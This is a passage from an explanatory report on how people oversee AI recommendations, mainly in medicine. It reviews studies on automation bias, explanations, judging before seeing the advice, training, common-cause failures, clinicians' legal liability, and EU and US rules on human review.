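But if the hospital had filed someone else's glucose results under that patient's name, the report would have matched the records and every check could have passed. The system also displays the original records below the report, which helps a doctor spot a mistake in the summary but not one in the records themselves. Its data-quality rating would not help either, because it counts how many of four key measurements are available without testing whether they are right. A new blood test would be a much stronger check.

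### Reviewing disagreements in breast screening

Many breast-screening programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram, so researchers can study what happens when AI is added as another check. The largest study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real world implementation of AI*).

According to *PRAIM Studie*, the software tagged mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. For mammograms it rated highly suspicious, it showed no alert at first. If the radiologist then judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert, which the developers call a safety net, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

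With the safety net, the radiologist commits to a reading before seeing the AI's mark, so that reading is more independent than those in the mammogram experiments, where radiologists saw the AI's rating from the start. This order also means the alert appears only when there is a real disagreement. The second look is not independent, since the radiologist now knows the AI's assessment and where to look, but its purpose is to settle the disagreement.

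Radiologists, by contrast, see the "normal" tags before they open a mammogram, so they know the AI's conclusion and may search less carefully. They can also infer from a missing tag that the AI was not confident the mammogram was normal. So even the first reading of a highly suspicious mammogram was not entirely free of the AI's influence.

With the AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so differences between the two groups of women could explain some of the gap, although the researchers adjusted for several such differences. The rates also combine the effects of the tags and the alerts, so we can't tell how many of the extra cancers radiologists found by reconsidering a disagreement and how many they found because they had more time for the untagged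 mammograms.

Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, isolated the review of disagreements more clearly. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. An AI then flagged cases for further human review, which found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. The radiologists had missed these cancers in the normal double reading, so the AI can't have missed exactly the same cancers as they did. Several team members worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, a company that makes such software.

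British data roughly indicate how much the cancers missed by AI and by human readers overlap. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in 2026, tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. The AI also detected 25% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a woman has received a clear result.

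An AI that made the same mistakes as the radiologists would have found none of the interval cancers. If its misses had been unrelated to theirs, it should have found about 54% of them, the same share as for cancers in general. The AI found 25% of them, which suggests that it and the radiologists share many misses, though fewer than this comparison implies, because some interval cancers were probably too small to see at the time of the screening or had not yet formed.

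Nobody acted on the AI's answers in that part of the study, and a radiologist might have dismissed some of its correct flags. When the researchers ran the system alongside live screening at 12 sites, again without influencing care, the cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold for raising a flag needed adjusting. A wrong threshold across a whole screening service would affect thousands of the AI's readings at once, even if each was independent of the radiologist's.

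### One cause, several failures

When one cause makes several supposedly separate checks fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. For example, aircraft measure airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow, and carry several so that pilots can compare their readings. Ice can make several probes fail at once. Fabre, Braca and colleagues point out in *A New Interface To Cope With Unreliable Airspeed Indications* that if something affects all the probes at the same time, the false speeds can look consistent, which makes the fault harder to detect.

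Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its pitot probes iced over. Airbus then developed a backup that estimates speed from the angle of attack. It uses different sensors and a different calculation, so it should still work when the pitot probes fail. But it can show a false speed when ice affects two angle-of-attack sensors at the same time. European regulators advise against using it above about 25,000 feet.

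A rare failure that affects both sensors can cancel most of the benefit of having a spare. If two sensors each fail independently on one flight in 1,000, both would fail on the same flight once in a million flights. If ice also disables both on one flight in 10,000, that rises to about 101 times in a million. A third sensor of the same kind would hardly help, because the ice would disable it too. If ice made two of three sensors show the same false reading, a computer that followed the majority would reject the correct one.

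Pilots can fly without relying on any of these sensors. For a given weight and configuration, a known combination of engine thrust and nose angle produces a roughly predictable speed, and the flight manual lists the settings. Fabre and colleagues tested a display that put these settings directly in front of the pilot and crossed out the airspeed indicator. The 22 participants, 20 of them professional pilots, each flew a simulated return to the airport with and without the display.

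The display reduced the pilots' average workload rating from 47 to 32 on a standard scale, but they did not hold their speed significantly better. The experiment therefore shows that a well-designed display can make an independent source easier to use. It does not show that pilots would know when to turn to that source, because the researchers had told them at the start which settings to use and that birds had destroyed the pitot probes.

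On 9 November 1979, screens at several American military command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack, and officers had to decide which source to trust. The command posts were far apart, but their agreement was very weak evidence of an attack because the same computer system supplied all their screens. A training scenario had got into the live warning system, which displayed it as real. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

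Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars that would have detected the missiles, and these showed no attack. This check worked because it used data that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. Asking another command post what its screen showed would have repeated the error.

On 3 June 1980, screens again showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The missile counts kept changing and the screens at different command posts did not match, which gave the officers an early reason for doubt. The sensors again detected no missiles. A faulty chip in a communications computer had been putting false numbers into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The officers had rightly rejected the warning, but the chip was still in place, and three days later the screens showed another false attack.

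## Do explanations, training or judging first help people catch errors?

An independent check needs a second person, sensor or system, and often none is available. A cheaper approach is to help experts judge the recommendation better on their own. The tool can explain its recommendation, experts can make their own judgement before seeing it, or an organisation can warn and train staff about the tool's mistakes.

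Explanations, training and judging first could each backfire by making people distrust right advice as well as wrong. Suppose a tool makes 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones, and a warning leads people to reject an extra one in ten of each. They would avoid ten more errors but reject 90 more right recommendations. The vague cyber-attack warning in the Munich simulation seemed to have this effect, because some pilots with a working needle turned too early after hearing it. A remedy is useful if people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

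### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians resist a biased model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause.

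Each clinician assessed two patients unaided, three with predictions from a normal model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. The table shows accuracy as the unaided rate of 73.0% plus the reported change.

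| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heatmaps did not discourage clinicians from following good advice, but they did little to help them resist bad advice. With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the 11 points that clinicians had lost. That gain may have been due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

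The biased pneumonia model's heatmaps highlighted bone, which becomes less dense with age, instead of the lungs. Clinicians could in principle have seen this and discounted the prediction, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To catch the error, they had to know what the colours meant, notice that the coloured areas were irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that the model was wrong rather than that it had detected a sign they had missed.

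Many errors would be harder to see than this one. A heatmap shows which part of the image mattered but not how the model interpreted it. A model that mistook fluid from heart failure for pneumonia could highlight the lungs, just as a correct model would. If the hospital had filed another patient's X-ray under this patient's name, the heatmap could highlight the relevant part of the lungs without revealing the mix-up.

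Other studies of medical images have found small benefits from explanations or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the increase from the heatmap was not statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues got a better result with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. These raised the average accuracy of 76 participants diagnosing melanoma by 2.8 percentage points compared with the AI's prediction alone, and experienced dermatologists gained about as much as others.

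We can't tell from overall averages like these whether explanations helped doctors reject wrong answers or accept right ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, heatmaps tended to make people less sure of their diagnosis, but that would help only if it happened mainly when the AI was wrong.

### Written explanations of skin images

A larger study compared heatmaps with plain-English explanations. *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, details the design and results.

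In the first of two experiments, 623 laypeople each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were melanoma or harmless moles. They judged every photograph with and without an AI's answer, which was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Everyone saw the AI's confidence in its answer. Depending on the group, they also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V, or nothing more.

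| Shown with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The types of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as would be expected if explanations simply made people more likely to follow the AI. Written explanations still gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points against 4.8 for confidence alone, because the AI was usually right. On these figures, they would do worse than confidence alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. People in the experiment were more accurate because they followed a good tool more often, and they would have had little protection from a bad one.

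The text was so persuasive partly because the researchers gave GPT-4V another model's diagnosis and had it justify it. GPT-4V could therefore make a plausible case for a wrong diagnosis too. When the other model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation included the fact that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a layperson would have had little reason to know that a harmless mole can also be asymmetrical. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

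The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph of a skin disease. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's answers raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

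That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians had so few correct answers to lose. Each saw about two or three wrong AI answers. At 11.5% accuracy, the average physician would have got only about 0.3 of those cases right without the AI. Physicians could also have followed bad advice without lowering their accuracy, by replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. Counting how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test.

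The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning they were right on some cases where the AI was right and on none where it was wrong. This suggests that experience helps, but the label partly measures skill, because someone who distrusted the AI but couldn't identify the disease would also be wrong on the cases the AI got wrong.

Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with a written explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). With written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without the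 AI, even when the AI was wrong. This is promising because physicians who know when to be unsure may ask a colleague, although the experiment did not allow them to.

A tool can also withhold some of its predictions instead of explaining them all. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians diagnosing the causes of acute respiratory failure. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a disease the patient has, possibly because some clinicians took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

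### Deciding before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues also varied the order in which people saw the AI's answer. Half the participants judged each photograph alone and then again with the AI. The others saw the AI's answer from the start, made a decision, and then reconsidered with the answer hidden. The final accuracy of the two groups differed by about half a percentage point among laypeople and two points among physicians, and neither difference was statistically significant.

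Seeing the AI's output first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential laypeople was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, although that difference could have been due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who received written explanations. The 153 physicians were spread across eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so that increase amounts to roughly four physicians. These results are too uncertain to support Columbia DBMI's description of the order as mattering almost as much as the person's expertise.

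Earlier experiments also suggest that judging first offers limited protection. The Swedish participants who classified eardrums and the radiologists in Milan often changed their initial answers after seeing wrong advice.

Recording an expert's first judgement shows what they thought before the tool could influence them, so a hospital can later find out whether its doctors tend to give up correct diagnoses or cling to wrong ones. It can also reveal a conflict that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the toddler's doctor had looked at her, guessed that she weighed about 11 kg, and written down a dose of 110 mg before opening the software, the recommendation of 225 mg would have needed an explanation.

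Judging first works only if the expert's first judgement does not depend on the same faulty input as the tool. Where possible, experts should make their first estimate from the patient or the original evidence, before they open the record that the tool uses.

Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that radiologists who had to record a provisional decision before seeing an AI's findings did not spend longer on the task. But they rated the AI's advice as less useful, so they may have discounted some good advice along with the bad.

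How much work or delay judging first adds depends on what the tool is for. Allegheny County's screeners had to take the details of a call anyway, so showing the score afterwards added no work. A breast-screening tool that tags mammograms as normal saves time partly because radiologists can read those mammograms more quickly, and much of that time would be lost if they had to do a full reading first. With an urgent alarm, such as a cockpit fire warning, there may be no time to form a view first.

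Zewe suggests a variation in which the user gives a diagnosis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. This might make the AI's answer seem less final, but a plausible alternative could still lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

### Warnings and training

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the tool makes mistakes. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this with 93 people, most of them psychology students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

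One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and was told to check all relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it afterwards.

| Average per person | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
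| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

People who received the warning checked more but did not make significantly better choices. For the second job, the only material they clearly checked more was the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which could not reveal the planted errors. They still rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions rated theirs. The extra checking may have made them more confident than their results justified.

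The warning might have helped more in a harder task, since even the group with basic instructions chose more than four of the five suitable applicants. Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better. But careful people may both check more and choose better, so this doesn't prove that making someone check would improve their choices.

The responsibility reminder had no clear effect on checking or choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment already expect the researchers to judge them, so a reminder adds little. They cite earlier research by Skitka and colleagues in which making people responsible for their accuracy reduced automation bias in simulated flight. In another of those flight studies, people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than people who were only prompted to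 verify it.

A short lesson can therefore help, but general knowledge of AI is not enough, since GPT-4o still misled the trained physicians. Experiencing a failure seems to work better, as it did for the Berlin students who had seen their aid give a wrong diagnosis. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* similarly recommends that clinicians practice in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and that they pause whenever the advice conflicts with the patient's condition.

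Training could also cover the known failures of a particular tool. For example, clinicians could learn that a model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80, so they would know when to trust it. The traffic-light ratings for ChatGPT's recommendations had a similar aim, but they applied to individual answers instead of types of patient.

Trials of such training with clinicians are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. A good trial would test clinicians on the failure they had learned about, on a failure they had not, and on correct advice. The Berlin students who learned to watch for missed alarms did not become more careful about wrong diagnoses, so clinicians may catch only the failure they have been taught. Such training also can't cover undiscovered faults, so Allegheny County could not have warned its screeners about the false zeros before it knew of them.

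### Showing the values that the tool used

Explanations usually describe how a model reached its answer, but a doctor who suspects a faulty input needs to know what data the model received. The toddler's mother caught the overdose because the discharge papers showed the weight. A dosing screen could make such errors easier to catch by showing "225 mg, based on a weight of 25 kg" next to the child's age. It could also show the time and source of the reading, which would help doctors spot outdated values and data from the wrong patient.

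A prototype for intensive care displayed some of this information. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The prototype showed the patient's vital signs over the previous 24 hours and the three factors that contributed most to the alert. For each patient, the clinicians saw two lists of factors, each produced by a different explanation method.

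The lists sometimes conflicted. For one patient, the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's existing alarm was at the top of the first list but missing from the second. Most clinicians were not very concerned about such conflicts as long as the prediction was accurate, because they would examine the patient either way. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor. A few clinicians warned that an unclear factor could confuse them or make them less certain.

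The clinicians' attitude is sensible for an alert that only prompts someone to look at a patient. It would be riskier for a recommended dose, where an explanation that doesn't fit the patient may be the only visible sign of an error. The interviews, published by Rahman and colleagues in 2026, can't show whether clinicians would notice such a sign, because every prediction they saw was correct and the displayed vital signs contained no planted faults.

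Kupfer and colleagues came closer to testing whether people choose better when they see more of the basis for a score. Half of their participants saw one suitability percentage for each applicant. The other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. This group spent longer on that first page but did not choose significantly more suitable applicants for either job. However, the three ratings were the AI's own assessments, so participants could not use them to discover that the AI had misread a qualification, as they could with the applicant's actual details.

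Neither study tested whether displaying input values helps people find a faulty one. Researchers could test this by putting a wrong weight into some patients' records, showing the weight beside the dose to half of the clinicians, and leaving the correct weight where clinicians could look it up. They would need to count how many clinicians corrected the record as well as how many rejected the dose, and include some unusual but correct weights to see whether the display made clinicians reject sound doses.

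Even a good display would help people catch only values that look wrong or that they can compare with a better source. A weight of 25 kg looks odd for a 17-month-old, and a row of zeros looks odd for a family with three earlier reports. But the emergency department's faulty scale gave a believable weight for an adult, so nobody reading it beside a heparin dose would have had reason to question it. The display could also make people less likely to consult the original records, as the researchers who studied the Allegheny glitch feared.

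## What stops an expert from acting on a justified doubt?

A doctor may notice that 25 kg is too heavy for a toddler and still hesitate to reject the dose. This hesitation comes from social pressure rather than automation bias, because the software hasn't misled the doctor. In Allegheny County, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged call, and two physicians in the Imperial simulation gave in when the nurse argued with them. Clinicians also have to consider what the patient will think of a disagreement, and how a court will judge it if the patient is harmed.

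Experiments rarely capture these pressures, since participants have no real patient to reassure and nobody can sue them. The results also would not distinguish clinicians who followed advice they doubted to avoid trouble from those who believed it.

### What patients make of a disagreement

The MPS Foundation, which is linked to an organisation that defends doctors against legal claims, funded a project on how clinicians interact with AI. The researchers wrote six scenarios of consultations involving an AI tool and asked a panel of patients to review them. When the clinician disagreed with the AI, panel members lost confidence in the clinician and said they would not know whom to trust. They also wondered why the AI was there if the clinician was not going to follow it.

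In one scenario, a patient came to harm after a clinician made a decision on which national guidance gave no clear answer. The panel expected the clinician to take the blame whether or not they had followed the AI's suggestion, but particularly if they had rejected it. One member thought a record of the AI's advice would leave the clinician with little defence.

The researchers worry that clinicians will give in to AI advice they doubt. If treatment A is right 80% of the time and treatment B 20%, a clinician should choose A, but may choose B if the AI recommends it, because that choice is easier to defend. They are most concerned about advice that seems second-best rather than plainly wrong.

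A panel discussing imaginary consultations can't show how often clinicians give in, or how patients would react to a doctor who explained the disagreement well. A parent would probably find "The computer has the wrong weight for her" more reassuring than "I don't agree with the computer".

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may absorb legal liability for AI as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. With most tools, the clinician can only accept a recommendation or replace it. Clinicians have little control over how the tool works and often can't tell how it reached its answer, but a court may still hold them responsible for the result.

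In England and Wales, a patient can sue the doctor more easily than the software company. To sue the company, the patient must prove a specific defect in the product, which is expensive when the model is hard to inspect. Software sold without hardware may not count as a product under the relevant 1987 law. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the hospital can pay as the doctor's employer, though it is liable in that role only if the court finds the doctor at fault. A doctor who then tries to recover money from the software company faces the same problems of proof, and the contract may rule out such a claim.

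This legal argument explains why clinicians may feel exposed, but not how they will respond. Lawton and colleagues expect many to switch the tool off, whereas the MPS Foundation's researchers fear that clinicians will defer to it. The argument is also not based on a count of cases, which are only beginning to appear. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

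*Accidental injustice* (2024) argues for pooling the risk, possibly through insurance that covers both clinicians and software companies. Lawton and colleagues also suggest tools that make no recommendation, so that clinicians have none to contradict. For example, a diabetes tool could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, then leave the choice to the patient and clinician.

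That design might give up some accuracy. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians on simulated emergencies with injured patients. The clinicians made more correct decisions when AI gave them both a summary of the patient's data and a recommendation than when they had no AI. The summary alone brought no clear improvement over no AI, but its results did not differ significantly from those with both.

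### How jurors judge a doctor who goes against the tool

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which US adults judged a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. The 1,356 participants included in the analysis rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

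*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants. It included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave. A higher rating means less blame.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
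|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Going against the AI lowered the doctor's rating by about 1.2 points in 2020, whichever dose the doctor gave, and by about 0.4 points in the 2023 US sample. Attitudes may have changed, but the two studies also recruited and excluded participants differently. The German physicians rated the doctor clearly lower only for giving an unusual dose against the AI's advice.

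Rejecting a recommendation also changes the dose, so a doctor who doubts one faces a different comparison. If the AI recommends the standard dose, rejecting it means giving an unusual one, and the 2020 rating falls from 5.77 to 3.87. The rating falls less, from 5.09 to 4.55, when the doctor rejects an unusual dose and returns to standard care, and none of the later samples showed a significant difference in that case. A doctor who replaced the toddler's 225 mg with the usual dose would be in the safer position. The legal risk is greater for a doctor who has good reason to reject a recommendation that looks standard.

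Jurors may be harsher when a radiologist misses something that the AI found. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes a study led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University, in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Participants sided with the patient 56% of the time when no AI was used, half the time when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters of the time when the AI had found it. When both had missed it, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

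*How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) describes a later experiment on a similar case. Mock jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice. According to AJMC (2026), it is unknown whether a second reading would also help the radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

In all these experiments the patient was harmed, so the doctors who rejected the AI's advice turned out to be wrong. A doctor who correctly rejects bad advice will usually have no injured patient to answer to. Tobia and colleagues therefore point out that a doctor should also consider how likely each choice is to cause harm.

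A rough calculation shows when fear of a lawsuit could change a decision. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that the tool is wrong, and that a wrong choice always harms the patient. In 100 such cases, following the tool would harm 80 patients and rejecting it would harm 20. Following it would reduce the doctor's legal risk only if harmed patients were more than four times as likely to win when the doctor had rejected the tool as when the doctor had followed it. In the brain-bleed case, the patient won about 1.5 times as often when the radiologist and the AI had disagreed as when both had missed the bleed. At that ratio, following the tool would be legally safer only if the doctor was less than 60% sure it was wrong. Real cases are messier, but the result fits the MPS Foundation researchers' concern about recommendations that seem second-best.

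### A written record of the disagreement

Software often keeps a record of its advice, so a doctor who rejects the advice may leave evidence for a future claim. In the interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one family doctor wondered whether a tool's suicide-risk flag would create liability if the patient died after the doctor had talked to them and judged that there was no immediate danger. A psychiatrist thought that the doctor would also be at fault for trusting the machine, because doctors are supposed to oversee it.

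The September article that Sánchez cites advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system produced it. A specific reason, such as "Weighed again at 11.3 kg, dose recalculated", should help the doctor's defence because it shows care. An entry with only "recommendation overridden" shows no more than that the doctor disagreed.

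The reasons clinicians write can also help other patients, because such comments have led researchers to faulty alerts. If clinicians fear that lawyers will read their comments, they may write vaguely, and the hospital will lose one of its better ways of finding faults.

### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

Even a clinician who doesn't fear blame needs a way to decide between their own judgement and an automated recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues examine three existing approaches and propose their own.

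The case for deferring is that a more accurate tool will usually be right. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, always siding with the tool left fewer errors than always siding with the expert. Bjerring and Busch, two philosophers whom Pozzi and colleagues discuss, argue that a doctor who cares about the evidence should defer to a superior system, although they worry about the effect on patient-centred care. But average accuracy doesn't show whether the tool has the right data for a particular patient. A doctor who has seen that the weight is wrong knows that this recommendation rests on bad data. Deferring is easier to defend when the clinician is only vaguely uneasy and the tool has done well on similar patients.

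Others want the human to be able to overrule the tool, because this protects patients from its errors and makes it clear who is responsible. But Pozzi and colleagues object that guidelines seldom explain when overruling is right, so a clinician could overrule the tool simply because they dislike algorithms. They cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system.

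Kempt and Nagel propose that a second physician should give an opinion whenever an AI's diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. Two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which neither can do with software. However, a second opinion takes time that a patient with a clot in the lung may not have, and the second physician may suggest yet another treatment. The rule also ignores cases where the physician and the AI agree on a wrong answer. In the 1,000 cases with 60 shared errors, it would require 130 second opinions and examine none of those errors.

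Pozzi and colleagues think all three approaches wrongly treat the clinician and the AI as opponents, one of whom must win. They would first ask what the disagreement is about. The two may be using different evidence, weighing the same evidence differently, or prioritizing different values. In their example of the 75-year-old with a clot and a history of bleeding, the physician might settle on a short course of blood thinner, which neither the physician nor the AI had proposed. The physician could also gather more evidence or repeat the diagnostic process.

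This approach works well when both sides have a point, but badly when one side has the wrong data. A doctor who split the difference between 113 mg and 225 mg would give the toddler 169 mg, still about 50% too much. The Imperial physicians' doses shifted towards unsafe advice in much this way. Pozzi and colleagues deliberately offer no standard protocol, so a clinician would have to recognise the kind of disagreement before choosing a response. Checking the tool's data against the patient before looking for a compromise would catch some of the cases where compromise is dangerous.

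### What the rules on human review assume

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be free to override its output or to decide, "in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system".

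These requirements did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, which include medical devices. The amendment also relaxed a duty on organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI, so they now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

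The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that duplicate those in medical device law. The committee, whose position is not yet law, still wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

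Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate some decision-support software as a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, the software must let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however clearly it shows the basis for its recommendations. The condition does not require doctors to carry out the review. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended that such software also alert professionals to missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. The agency revised that guidance in January 2026, but the review condition comes from the Act.

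Both sets of rules assume that people who can examine a recommendation and are free to reject it will usually reject it when it is wrong. The Imperial physicians stopped most of the extreme doses, but heatmaps barely helped clinicians resist a biased model, and some of the Berlin students opened every reading they needed and still missed the error. The experiments on jurors also suggest that a clinician who spots an error may still find it safer to agree with the recommendation.
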